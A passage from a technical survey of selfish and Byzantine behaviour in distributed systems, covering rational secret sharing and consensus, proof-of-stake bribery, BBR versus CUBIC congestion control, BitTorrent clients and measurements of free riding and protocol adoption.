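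Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows the maximum number. Nobody gains by sending a share in the last round, because others have no later round in which to respond. Everyone therefore treats the second-to-last round as the last, and the argument works back to the first. The full proof is much longer, because Halpern and Teague must check at each step that earlier deletions have not removed strategies the argument needs. They acknowledge that the result depends on their test and does not hold for sequential equilibria.

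Their solution is to make the end unpredictable. In a simple version, each of three people tosses a coin and announces a share only on heads. They then reveal their coins. If all three announced their shares, everyone learns the secret. If someone tossed heads but withheld a share, the others stop for good. Otherwise, the dealer issues new shares and they try again. A cheater who has tossed heads learns the secret alone if the other two coins are also heads, which happens with probability 1/4. If not, the others catch the cheater and nobody learns it. If learning the secret together is worth 1 and nobody learning it is worth 0, cheating is better only if learning it alone is worth more than 4.

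This version fails if exactly two coins are heads, because the third person receives two shares, adds their own and learns the secret alone without cheating. In the final version, the three first find out whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing their coins. A person announces only if the number is odd and their own coin is heads, so if anyone announces, either one person does or all three do.

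Let α be the probability of heads. A person who should announce knows that the other two coins are either both heads or both tails. Withholding succeeds only if they are both heads, which has a probability of

α² / [α² + (1 − α)²].

A smaller α makes cheating less attractive but lengthens the process, which takes 5/α³ rounds of messages on average.

| Probability of heads, α | Chance that cheating succeeds | Cheating pays if learning alone is worth more than | Average number of rounds |
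|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 1/5 | 5 | 135 |
| 1/4 | 1/10 | 10 | 320 |

To choose α, the designer has to know roughly how much each person values learning the secret alone. The method also requires messages to arrive on schedule, and Halpern and Teague conjectured that no protocol would work without this.

Halpern and Teague also concluded that the method could not work for two people who each hold a necessary share. Dov Gordon and Jonathan Katz showed in 2006 that two people could share a secret if the dealer did not always issue shares of the real one, as Halpern and Teague's dealer does. In their protocol, the dealer issues shares of the real secret with probability β, and otherwise shares of a dummy value that people recognise only after combining the shares. If the value is a dummy, the dealer tries again. If one person withholds a share, the other quits, so cheating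 succeeds only with probability β. If learning the secret alone is worth 10 times as much as learning it together, any β below 1/10 deters cheating. With β just below 1/10, the process takes slightly more than ten attempts on average.

Halpern and Teague extended their method to computing a result from everyone's private information, such as who is the richest, without revealing anything else. Some results cannot be obtained even with a trusted referee. For example, if each person privately holds a 0 or a 1 and everyone wants to know whether the sum is odd, a participant who lies to the referee can work out the right answer while everyone else believes the wrong one.

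### Agreeing on a value when computers may crash

*Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (2017) notes that the leader-election protocol does not tolerate crashes. If a number is missing, the other participants stop the election, because they cannot tell a crash from cheating.

In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) studied selfish participants who may also crash. Each starts with a preferred value, 0 or 1, and those who don't crash must all agree on a value that at least one participant preferred. For fairness, if c of the n participants prefer a value and don't crash, that value must win with probability at least c/n. Participants most want their own value to win, but prefer agreement on the other value to no agreement.

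Halpern and Vilaça proved that no fair protocol is an ex post equilibrium if even one participant may crash, including when messages arrive on schedule. Suppose that participant i prefers 1 and everyone else prefers 0. If i crashes before sending anything, the others have no sign that anyone wanted 1, so they must choose 0. If i never crashes, fairness requires that 1 sometimes wins. Suppose i instead crashes a little later each time, after sending one more message. A single extra message to some participant j must then change the result from certainly 0 to possibly 1. Since j prefers 0, it gains by pretending that the message never arrived.

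Protocols that tolerate crashes do not prevent this, because the others still reach agreement. The deviation only changes which value they agree on.

To profit, j has to know when i will crash. Halpern and Vilaça therefore replaced the ex post requirement with the assumption that participants know only the probabilities of different crash patterns. They also assumed that crashes are equally likely to affect any participant, and that if one participant stops passing on news, the news is still likely to reach the others by another route.

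A simple protocol fails even then. Suppose participants exchange their values, pass on everything they receive and then pick one value at random. If participant 2 crashes after reaching only participant 1, then participant 1 can pretend to crash as well. Participant 2's value is lost, but participant 1's value stays in the draw because the others already have it. With ten participants, its chance of winning rises from 1/10 to 1/9. The risk is that too many others really crash, so that the rest count more crashes than the protocol allows and give up on agreement.

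The improved protocol counts only the values of participants who still seem to be working in the first round without a new crash. It also uses Shamir's secret sharing to keep the random numbers that decide the winner hidden until the last round. In every round, participants report whom they have heard from and include random numbers from earlier messages as proof that they received those messages. If the reports conflict, the participants do not reach agreement.

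Suppose that ten participants still seem to be working and four of them, including participant 1, prefer 1. If participant 1 follows the protocol, 1 wins with probability 4/10. If it pretends to crash, it usually removes its own value from the draw, which lowers the probability to 3/9. In rare cases, its silence may also hide someone else's crash and change the result in its favour. The second assumption limits the probability of this to 1/10. Even if 1 always won in those cases, the total would be at most

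1/10 + 9/10 × 3/9 = 4/10,

the same as for following the protocol. Halpern and Vilaça showed that the other possible deviations don't pay either. The protocol is therefore an equilibrium if n > f + 1, where f is the maximum number of crashes.

They believe their assumptions fit many practical systems. But crashes would not be equally likely for everyone if, for example, several participants rented machines from the same company.

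### Coalitions and Byzantine participants

Real systems may contain both groups that collude for profit and computers that behave in ways profit does not explain. A survey by Abraham and colleagues describes a separate protection against each. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no group of up to k participants can deviate together so that every member gains. It is t-immune if arbitrary behaviour by up to t participants does not harm the others.

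One of the survey's examples, a bargaining game, shows the difference between resilience and immunity. If everyone stays, each player gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can improve on 2, so everyone staying is a resilient equilibrium. But it is not immune, because one player who leaves for no good reason reduces everyone else's payoff to 0.

A (k,t)-robust equilibrium provides both kinds of protection and also rules out any deviation that benefits k participants with the help of t others who behave arbitrarily. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

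Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Joseph Halpern and co-authors studied in 2006 and 2008 when participants could replace a trusted referee by exchanging messages among themselves. Participants can do so without knowing each other's preferences if n > 3k + 3t, where n is the number of participants, k the number who may collude and t the number who may be Byzantine. Withstanding a colluding pair and one Byzantine participant therefore requires at least ten participants. Smaller groups need further help, such as cryptography or a way to punish deviators. With no colluders (k = 0), the condition becomes n > 3t, the usual limit for Byzantine faults.

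These results assume that sending messages does not reduce a participant's utility. If it does, the survey shows that no useful protocol can be even (1,1)-robust, however many participants there are. Some participant i has to send the first message to some participant j. If j is Byzantine and never communicates with anyone, i would do better by not sending it. In a robust equilibrium, i must not be able to gain by deviating this way, whichever participant is Byzantine.

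The BAR model, which combines Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants, avoids this problem by specifying what rational participants expect. In the backup system of Aiyer and colleagues, rational participants expect Byzantine ones to do whatever would hurt them most. Following the protocol is then an equilibrium if fewer than a third of the computers are Byzantine. Participants with more optimistic expectations might do better by deviating. The guarantee also does not cover coalitions.

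In *BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues explain that such protocols are hard to design because tolerating Byzantine participants takes extra messages, which selfish participants would rather not send. In a protocol for passing on a leader's announcement, for example, a participant could save effort by claiming that it heard nothing. Clement and colleagues require anyone who makes this claim to send enough useless data that the claim takes more effort than telling the truth. Their protocol also avoids redundant messages, so a participant who skips one risks losing the result that everybody wants. This works only if each participant values the result more than the effort of sending its messages.

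### Deposits and bribes

Recent work on consensus mainly concerns proof-of-stake blockchains. Their participants deposit coins, vote on blocks and can lose their deposits for voting for conflicting blocks. A block usually becomes final when more than two thirds of the participants sign it.

Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025), in *CoBRA*, assume that rational participants want to maximise their profit and may accept bribes from Byzantine ones. They prove that no protocol of this kind is secure if the two groups together make up a third or more of the participants and messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time.

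For example, suppose that 34 of 100 participants collude and a network failure splits the other 66 into two halves. The coalition signs one block with the first half and a conflicting block with the second, so each block has 67 signatures. It can then spend the same coins on both sides. It may lose its deposits once the halves reconnect, but it still profits if its purchases are worth more than the deposits.

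If everyone knows an upper limit on message delays, consensus remains possible unless the coalition exceeds two thirds of participants. The CoBRA protocol tolerates up to a third Byzantine and another third rational participants. It limits the value of the transactions that can become final within the maximum message delay, so cheating cannot bring in more than it costs. Avarikioti and colleagues proved that some such limit is necessary. Users do not have to wait when more than five sixths of participants provably support a block, and participation in Ethereum and Cosmos exceeded that level in over 99 percent of the blocks Avarikioti and colleagues examined.

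The model counts only profits that the blockchain itself guarantees. It excludes promises, which it assumes nobody would believe, and contracts enforced elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not cover someone who has bet on a fall in the coin's price.

An earlier protocol, TRAP, rewards members of a coalition for exposing it. It works if

n > max(3k/2 + 3f, 2(k + f)),

where k is the number of rational and f the number of Byzantine participants. With 100 participants, 20 of them Byzantine, it can tolerate 26 rational ones. But TRAP covers a single decision and assumes a maximum value that the coalition can steal. Avarikioti and colleagues object that in a blockchain, which makes one decision after another, the losses can accumulate without limit.

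*STAKE* (October 2026) describes a protocol that distributes the deposits of Byzantine participants among those who betray the coalition. Participants must stake a small part of their liquid funds, which protects the protocol from unexpected delays that would make CoBRA vulnerable. The stated goal is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. Bribery makes this harder, because the more Byzantine participants there are, the more money they can offer. *STAKE* also points out that no consensus protocol can resist coalitions of every size, since a large enough coalition can always block agreement. The leader-election theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that nobody wants to block the result.

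### Recurring design tools

The same few tools appear in most of these protocols, and each has a cost:

- **Simultaneous moves** prevent participants from adapting their choices to those of others. If messages may arrive at any time, the designer has to use secret shares or scrambled commitments instead.
- **Random endings** ensure that there is no last round in which cheating is safe. They also make the protocol take longer.
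- **Punishment** usually means cancelling the result for everyone. It deters only participants who want a result, so a single Byzantine participant can use it to stop the system.
- **Audits**, such as comparing lists or demanding receipts, expose lies. They require extra messages, which selfish participants may skip if messages are costly.
- **Payments and deposits** let the designer rely on sums of money instead of guesses about preferences, but profits made outside the system may be larger.

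Inertial mining and fair queueing do not need to detect or punish anyone, because a deviator mostly loses its own blocks or packets.

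## Laboratory experiments with selfish software

Researchers have measured deviators' gains in practice mainly for congestion control and file sharing. They install the selfish software on their own machines, so their experiments can show that a deviation works and how it harms others, but not whether anyone else would choose to run it.

### CUBIC against BBR

CUBIC, a successor to Reno, also treats packet loss as a sign of congestion. After a loss, it cuts its window to 0.7 of its previous size. The window then grows quickly back towards that size, levels off, and speeds up again if no more packets are lost. On its own, CUBIC keeps filling the router's queue until it overflows.

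Google introduced BBR in 2016. A BBR sender estimates how fast the link can deliver its packets and how long a round trip takes when the queue is empty, instead of waiting for losses. The product of the two, the bandwidth-delay product, is the amount of data that fills the path without a queue, and BBR keeps at most twice its estimate of this amount in transit. In one round trip out of eight, BBR sends a quarter faster to look for spare capacity, and in the next it sends a quarter slower to clear any queue it has built. Every ten seconds it almost stops for a fifth of a second to drain the queue and measure the round trip again. The first version, BBRv1, mostly ignores losses.

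Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022), in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, asked whether every sender would end up using BBR. They had up to 50 senders share one link of 50 or 100 million bits per second (Mbps) for two minutes at a time. They ran every possible mix, from no BBR senders to all BBR, ten times. A mix counted as a Nash equilibrium if no sender could have got more throughput by being the only one to switch.

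A lone BBR sender does well among CUBIC senders because of a measurement error. When it pauses to measure the round-trip time with an empty queue, CUBIC's packets are still in the queue, so it overestimates that time and sets its limit on data in transit too high.

Mishra and colleagues turned this into equations. Measure all data in bandwidth-delay products, and suppose the queue holds B, of which BBR's packets take up b. Because BBR keeps twice its estimate in transit, the round trip settles at twice the time BBR measured. CUBIC must then have had (B − 1)/2 in the queue when BBR measured, just after CUBIC backed off. At that moment CUBIC's total data in transit was also 0.7 times what it had been when the queue overflowed. Together these conditions give

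(B − 1)/2 + [(B − 1)/2] / [(B − 1)/2 + b] = 0.7(B − b)(1 + 1/B),

and BBR's share of the link is b/B. For B = 3 the solution is b = 1.5, so BBR gets half the link. If all the CUBIC senders back off together, the same equation applies to groups of any size. The BBR senders then split half the link among themselves, however many there are. With ten senders on a 100 Mbps link, the model gives these speeds:

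| Senders using BBR | Each BBR sender (Mbps) | Each CUBIC sender (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 16.7 |

The mix of five and five is an equilibrium. A CUBIC sender that switched would be one of six BBR senders and get 8.3 Mbps, and a BBR sender that switched would get the same. Under the equation, BBR gets about three quarters of the link when the queue holds 1.5 bandwidth-delay products and about a third when it holds ten, so the equilibrium has fewer BBR senders when the queue is longer.

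In the experiments, each BBR sender's throughput also fell as the number of BBR senders grew. The measured throughput lay between this prediction and a second one for CUBIC senders that back off one at a time.

If all senders have the same round-trip time, an equilibrium must exist even if the equations are somewhat off. When a few BBR senders compete with many CUBIC senders, each BBR sender gets more than an equal share of the bandwidth. When everyone uses BBR, each sender gets an equal share on average. If BBR's average stays above the equal share at every mixture in between, everyone switches and all-BBR is the equilibrium. Otherwise the average falls to the equal share at some mixture, where no sender gains by switching algorithms. This argument does not determine which case applies, so the prediction of a lasting mixture rests on the model and the experiments.

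With 50 senders, Mishra and colleagues found equilibria inside the predicted range except when the queue was very long. Several neighbouring mixes were often equilibria, because switching algorithms near the equilibrium changes a sender's throughput very little. They also ran 30 senders with round trips of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds. Equilibria still existed, and the senders using CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips.

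Some senders care more about delay than throughput, and BBR was designed partly to shorten queues. But all senders at a link wait in the same queue. In a test with ten senders, the delay hardly changed until all ten used BBR, so a sender could not shorten its own wait by switching alone.

### Short transfers and other objections

Mishra and colleagues tested only long transfers. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper opened by Taht (2022), Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, objected to this choice. Web pages and other short transfers constantly join a link and cause losses as they arrive. According to Cardwell, a CUBIC sender with a fair share of 25 Mbps and a 30-millisecond round trip cannot use that share if these losses occur more than about once every two seconds. At 10 Gbps and 100 milliseconds, it needs about 40 seconds between losses. Cardwell wrote that BBR was meant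 to withstand these losses, not to outdo CUBIC in long, steady transfers.

Such an advantage comes from CUBIC's slow recovery, so it need not shrink as BBR spreads and could push the equilibrium towards more BBR. In the chat at a 2023 meeting of the IETF, which develops Internet standards, Mishra agreed that a range of transfer sizes would change the equilibrium mix.

*Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance* (Srivastava, Fund and Panwar, 2023) uses experiments to argue for a different forecast, at least for part of the network. Such studies can disagree partly because BBR keeps changing. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing the 2023 experiments, that small edits to BBR's code can substantially alter its behaviour. For example, between two versions of Linux that researchers had used for their tests, programmers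 allowed BBRv1 to exceed its usual limit on data in transit when acknowledgements arrive in bursts.

Sarpkaya and colleagues then ran all three versions of BBR against a single CUBIC sender, with queues from 1 to 64 bandwidth-delay products.

| Version | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 (2016) | More than its fair share | Less than its fair share |
| BBRv2 (2019) | Less | Less |
| BBRv3 (2023) | About its fair share | Less |

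In these experiments, BBRv2 looks like a poor choice for anyone who wants throughput. Mishra and colleagues had found that a few BBRv2 senders in a group of ten did better than the CUBIC senders, but the set-ups differ. Many of the 2025 runs put several BBR senders against one CUBIC sender, and Mishra's curve would also predict a poor result for BBR when it is in the majority. Neither of the older models that Sarpkaya and colleagues tested described BBRv3 well.

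A third group doubts that senders' speeds settle at all. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran ten senders on an emulated 100 Mbps link with a queue of 1.5 bandwidth-delay products. When between one and five of them used BBR, the two groups' speeds rose and fell persistently. The cause is BBR's pause every ten seconds:

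1. If CUBIC has a large window when BBR pauses, the queue does not empty, and BBR's estimate of the round trip comes out too high (by about 34 percent in one run).
2. For the next ten seconds BBR keeps too much data in transit, which causes losses and forces CUBIC to shrink.
3. At the next pause CUBIC's window is small, so the queue empties and BBR measures correctly and slows down.
4. CUBIC grows again, and after one or more further pauses the cycle restarts.

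A steady-state model, like that of Mishra and colleagues, cannot show this. In these tests it predicted BBR's share less accurately than a model that tracks speeds over time. BBR senders took a disproportionate share in every mix, most of all when they were few. If that held on real links with queues of this length, CUBIC senders would always gain by switching, and everyone would use BBR at equilibrium. An equilibrium between algorithms can still exist while speeds oscillate, as long as senders choose by average throughput.

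The newest tests are designed to find the settings in which a new algorithm does the most damage. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the fraction of its throughput that a CUBIC sender loses compared with having the link to itself, then subtracts the fraction it would lose under equal sharing. A score of zero means that BBR takes no more than its fair share. In one test, where a single BBR sender competed with five CUBIC senders on a 25 Mbps link, BBRv1 scored 0.68 and BBRv3 scored 0.09.

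BBRv3 also did much less harm than BBRv1 on most other slow links with short round trips, but it was about as harmful on fast links with long round trips. A long CUBIC transfer took about as long to regain its speed after four ten-second BBRv3 transfers as after four ten-second BBRv1 transfers. The IETF will not standardise proposed new versions of BBR until they coexist better with CUBIC. This gives Google a reason to care about these scores that a model of throughput alone leaves out.

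### A switch that often does not pay

A sender can also lose by adopting newer software before others do. TCP Prague is a congestion control algorithm for L4S, a scheme that aims to keep queues extremely short. L4S routers mark packets as soon as a small queue forms, and Prague slows down in proportion to the fraction of marked packets. The router keeps Prague's packets in a separate queue from those of ordinary senders. L4S needs changes at the sender, the receiver and the router, and nobody can make all three alone.

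Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *To switch or not to switch to TCP Prague?*, tested what a sender gets by switching first. One Prague sender shared a 100 Mbps link with one ordinary sender for 60 seconds, and they repeated each run ten times with different types and lengths of queue. Against CUBIC, the results depended on the router:

| Queue at the shared link | Result for the Prague sender |
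|---|---|
| Drop-tail, no marking | Fair share, but no special reduction in delay |
| One queue with marking, CUBIC responds to marks | More than its fair share |
| One drop-tail queue with marking, CUBIC ignores marks | Less than its fair share |
| One queue that marks packets but drops those of senders that ignore marks (CoDel), CUBIC ignores marks | More than its fair share |
| Fair queueing | Fair share |
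| Two queues, designed for L4S | About 40 percent of the link, with queueing delay below 1 millisecond |

Prague consistently achieved a delay below 1 millisecond only with the L4S router, so a sender who adopts it early usually gains little. Even at that router, a BBRv2 sender that did not respond to marks took most of the capacity. In the single queues where Prague gains, it takes capacity from CUBIC, because CUBIC cuts its window sharply after a mark or a lost packet, while Prague slows only slightly after a mark.

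Prague has an optional safeguard meant to detect such a queue and make Prague behave like Reno. The safeguard improved fairness in those queues, but it sometimes misidentified an L4S router as an old one. Prague then cut its window sharply in response to the router's frequent marks and got very little capacity. An operator that enables the safeguard to protect other people's traffic therefore risks slowing its own.

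The fair-queueing result matches the theory. Routers that give each sender its own queue remove both the gain from aggressive software and the penalty for gentle software. Ware and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for the L4S router and also found cases where three Prague senders got more than three CUBIC senders. The worst harm score they found was 0.26, compared with 0.81 for BBR.

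### BitTorrent and BitTyrant

BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, is designed to reward cooperation. It cuts a file into pieces, and the peers that want the file, called a swarm, trade pieces with one another. Under a rule called tit-for-tat, each peer uploads to a few others at a time, mainly those that have recently sent it data fastest, and revises the list every ten seconds. Each peer also uploads to one other peer picked at random, changing its pick every thirty seconds, to find better partners. These random uploads also give newcomers their first pieces. Peers that already have the whole file, called seeds, upload without receiving anything.

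Tit-for-tat resembles the repeated relay game, in which each computer stops relaying for a partner that refuses. But a BitTorrent peer ranks its partners by how much they upload and sends data to those at the top. A partner that uploads enough to be chosen gains nothing by sending more, yet a standard client splits its upload capacity evenly, regardless of how much each partner requires in order to reciprocate.

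Suppose a peer can upload 100 kilobytes per second and gives 20 to each of five partners, who each send back 15, for a total of 75. If 12 would have been enough to stay on each partner's list, the peer could have served eight similar partners with 96 kilobytes per second and received 120, a gain of 60 percent.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, built BitTyrant, a client that estimates the lowest upload rate that will earn a return from each possible partner and how much that partner will send back. It serves partners in order of how much they return per unit uploaded, highest first, until its upload capacity runs out. It gradually lowers its upload rate to a partner that keeps sending and raises the rate if the partner stops. Its messages follow the protocol exactly, so other clients cannot easily distinguish it from a slower standard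 client.

Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant in live swarms of ordinary users. For a client with 1 Mbps of upload capacity, the median gain in download performance was 70 percent. They found that a peer benefits from using BitTyrant whether or not others use it, so standard BitTorrent behaviour was not an equilibrium in the swarms they studied.

When everyone used BitTyrant, average performance within a swarm could be worse than with standard clients. A fast peer gains nothing by uploading beyond the threshold, but the extra capacity speeds up other peers' downloads. Slow peers depend on this surplus and can lose it when fast peers become strategic. The pay-offs then resemble those of the one-off relay game.

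In *On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers*, Carra, Neglia and colleagues examined BitTyrant's features separately to see which produced its gain. They attributed most of the gain to BitTyrant opening more connections, and less to its careful division of upload capacity. They also found that the advantage disappears when most peers adopt the client. This conflicts with the claim that a peer benefits from using BitTyrant whatever the others do, though both teams found that widespread use can make a swarm less efficient.

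Thomas Locher, Patrick Moor and colleagues had gone further in 2006 with BitThief, a client that never uploads any real data. It connects to as many peers as it can and downloads from seeds and from the random uploads that each peer provides. BitThief downloaded entire files and reached high speeds even in swarms without seeds. The random uploads let newcomers start downloading, so a designer cannot simply remove them to keep BitThief out.

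These experiments are strong evidence that the deviations work, since the other peers were real and did not know about the test. They do not show how many users would install such a client. A user would have to find it, trust it and notice the difference, and download times do not measure those obstacles.

### BAR Gossip: a protocol that expects selfish clients

In 2006, Harry Li, Allen Clement and colleagues built BAR Gossip, a streaming system for the mix of Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants in the BAR model. A broadcaster divides a live stream into small pieces called updates, which are useless after a deadline, and sends each one to a few randomly chosen clients. The clients then spread the updates by trading with one another in rounds.

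In ordinary gossip protocols, each client picks a random partner in every round and passes on whatever the partner lacks. A selfish client could contact many partners instead of one, seek out the best supplied, or take updates and give none. BAR Gossip closes off these options one by one:

- **Choice of partner.** A client derives its partner for each round from its own digital signature on the round number. The result is unpredictable to others in advance, but the partner can check it, and refuses anyone who should have contacted somebody else.
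- **Honest lists.** Before seeing the other's list of updates, each client sends a scrambled summary of its own, which it cannot change later. It therefore cannot tailor the list to what the other has.
- **Equal trade.** The two clients exchange the same number of updates, in encrypted form, and only afterwards the keys. By then each has already paid most of the cost of the trade. Sending the key costs very little, and a client that holds it back keeps receiving requests for it.
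- **Proof of cheating.** Clients sign what they send. If the decrypted contents turn out to be junk, the victim can show the signed message to the broadcaster, which expels the cheater.

A client that has fallen behind has nothing to offer in an equal trade. A second kind of exchange lets it receive new updates in return for old ones or, if it has none, for meaningless data. Sending meaningless data uses more bandwidth than sending real updates, so a client has no reason to pretend it has nothing useful.

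| Clients | Updates delivered in time |
|---|---|
| All selfish, acting separately | Over 99 percent |
| Up to 40 percent colluding, the rest following the protocol | Over 95 percent |
| 20 percent Byzantine, the others selfish | Over 93 percent |

Unlike BitTorrent, BAR Gossip needs no long memory of who behaved well, because each trade is worthwhile to both clients on its own. The overhead consists of signatures, encryption and key messages for every trade, plus the meaningless data, which deliberately uses up bandwidth. The delivery rates show that the system keeps working under the selfish strategies and attacks that Li and colleagues programmed, but they don't rule out a better deviation. The claim that none exists rests on the accompanying equilibrium argument, which covers clients acting alone but not the colluding groups in the second row.

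Viewers notice when several percent of a video stream is missing, and a client that cannot choose its partner has trouble replacing an update that fails to arrive. Two years later, members of the same group built FlightPath, which accepts an approximate equilibrium, in which clients may gain a little by deviating but are assumed not to bother if the gain is small enough. This let the designers allow clients to choose among several partners and adjust to departures. FlightPath cut interruptions by several orders of magnitude compared with earlier systems, even with a tenth of the clients malicious and the rest selfish.

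## Measurements of running networks

Researchers who install selfish software on their own machines know which machines are deviating. Observers of a public network must infer this from passing messages, server behaviour or permanent records. Some deviations leave no record, and one owner may run many machines. Observers also cannot tell whether a user chose a setting for gain or never changed it.

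### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000, had no central server. Each computer passed searches on to its neighbours, and a computer with a matching file replied so that the searcher could download it directly. Sharing files used the owner's bandwidth and earned the owner nothing. As in the one-off relay game, a selfish user would download without sharing.

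Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, measured how many users shared no files. They modified a Gnutella program to record the messages passing through it, which included the number of files each computer offered, and ran it for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. Of the 33,335 computers they counted, 66 percent shared no files. Allowing for transfers that some users' network equipment would block, they put the figure at up to 69 percent.

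The top 1 percent of computers on Gnutella offered 37 percent of the shared files, and the top 20 percent offered 98 percent. Many of the rest shared files that nobody looked for. Of 11,585 computers that shared files, 63 percent never answered a search, while the top 1 percent gave 47 percent of the answers. Adar and Huberman warned that those few machines could become overloaded, and that anyone who wanted to shut Gnutella down would need to sue only their owners.

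Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005) repeated the measurement in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, using a one-week recording made in 2004. According to a later summary by Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee in *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems*, the share of free riders had risen to 85 percent, and the top 1 percent of computers still served almost half of all files. They suspected that prosecutions for copyright infringement had made people less willing to share.

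Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*. In June 2005 they used a fast crawler to map the whole network, then asked each machine for its list of files. Only 15 percent of the machines that answered shared nothing.

| Study | Period | Method | Share offering no files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adar and Huberman | 24 hours, August 2000 | Recorded passing messages | 66% |
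| Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine | One week, 2004 | Recorded passing messages | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13 June 2005 | Asked each computer for its list | 15% |

Users are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Zhao and colleagues reached only 410,512 of the 2.2 million computers on their map, because most of the others were behind firewalls or had already left. If none of the missing computers shared anything, 84 percent of all the computers on the map were sharing nothing, almost the same as in 2004. If all of them shared, the figure would be about 3 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on which computers a study can reach.

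These researchers' explanations for changes in free riding are guesses, though they fit selfish behaviour. The threat of a lawsuit makes sharing riskier. Zhao and colleagues pointed to faster home connections, which make sharing less of a burden, and to software companies that encouraged their users to share.

Default settings make it harder to tell whether users chose how much to share. Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, shared each user's download folder by default. Adar and Huberman noted that many users got around this. They also saw users with fast connections claim to be on a slow modem, which discouraged others from downloading from them. Such a false claim is better evidence of deliberate deviation than an empty folder, because the user had to do something to make it.

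Gnutella grew despite free riding. It had around two million simultaneous users in mid-2005, about three times as many as a year earlier.

### Which congestion control websites use

The owner of a website, or the company that hosts it, decides which congestion control algorithm its servers run. The laboratory work on CUBIC and BBR predicted a lasting mixture, because BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it. Surveys of websites offer a rough test of that prediction.

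*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, Sun and colleagues, 2019) examined the 20,000 most popular websites between July and October 2019. Its tool connected to each site hundreds of times, deliberately dropped packets, and identified the congestion control algorithm from how the server's congestion window changed. CUBIC ran on 30.7 percent of the sites and BBR on 17.75 percent. Another 0.84 percent, all Google sites, ran a modified BBR.

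"The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census" found that three years after BBR's release, it was the most common congestion control algorithm among the 250 most popular websites. The census estimated that BBR carried at least 40 percent of Internet traffic because Google's services, including YouTube, used it. It also forecast that BBR would overtake CUBIC.

It had not done so by 2023. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, surveyed 20,000 popular websites again between June and October of that year. Most sites now blocked the old tool as a suspected attack, so they built a gentler one. It adds delay near the measuring computer and tracks how much unacknowledged data is in transit. In tests on servers with known algorithms, it was right 96.7 percent of the time. The measurements came from five cities or regions, three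 of which appear here:

| Algorithm | 2019 | 2023, from Ohio | 2023, from Mumbai | 2023, from São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 30.7% | 41% | 44.1% | 34.9% |
| BBR, all identified versions | 18.6% | 15.5% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| Unknown | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 38% |

Mishra and colleagues took BBR's stalled growth as support for their prediction. A mixed equilibrium would stall BBR's growth, but so would several other causes.

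The list of popular websites had changed so much that only 52 percent of the sites appeared in both surveys. Some of these had moved from BBR to CUBIC. The 2024 paper gives the figure as 12 percent, but describes it in one place as a share of all the sites in both surveys and in another as a share of those that had used BBR, which would mean far fewer sites moved. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other sites, hosted about three quarters of the sites that moved. A single decision there could therefore account for most of these moves, and the owners of sites such as bbc.com may not have known about it.

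Reclassifying the sites hosted by a second company, Akamai, could reverse the trend. The 2023 survey classified these sites, roughly 6 percent of the total, as using an undocumented Akamai algorithm. *CCAnalyzer* (2024), which describes a rival measuring tool, suggests that Akamai had largely switched to BBR. If that is right, counting those sites would raise BBR's share as seen from Ohio to about 21.5 percent, higher than in 2019.

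Operators also choose an algorithm to suit the content. Most video and music services in the 2023 survey used BBR for their streams, while some used CUBIC for advertisements and other fixed content. When Apple's video service used both in the same session, the advertisement sometimes slowed the video. Amazon's main site used BBR everywhere except Mumbai, where it used CUBIC. A mixture of algorithms could therefore persist because senders have different needs, even if they do not compete in the way the model assumes.

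Counting sites gives a small shop's page the same weight as YouTube. The 2023 survey also listed the algorithms of nine services that together carried about 56 percent of Internet traffic. Services using some version of BBR carried 21 percent of all Internet traffic, Netflix carried 14 percent using Reno, and services using CUBIC carried 11 percent. The 2019 estimate of 40 percent for BBR used an earlier traffic report and a different list of services, so the difference between the two estimates does not show that BBR's share declined.

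The mixture is an equilibrium only if no site would gain by switching, and no survey has measured this. No newer census has replaced the one from 2023. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) describes CUBIC as dominant but cites earlier work for this.

### Searching blockchains for selfish miners

Selfish miners withhold blocks, but other nodes can't see when a miner first found a block. Some proposed tests look at orphan blocks, since a selfish miner creates more of them and sometimes several in a row. The final chain leaves orphans out, so an observer has to record them as they happen. According to *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023), researchers have mostly tried these tests in simulations.

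Sheng-Nan Li, Carlo Campajola and Claudio Tessone avoided the problem with a test that uses only the final chain, which anyone can download. They described it in *Twisted by the Pools* (2022), which was published in a journal in 2024. A selfish miner releases several secret blocks together, so its blocks should follow one another more often than they would by chance.

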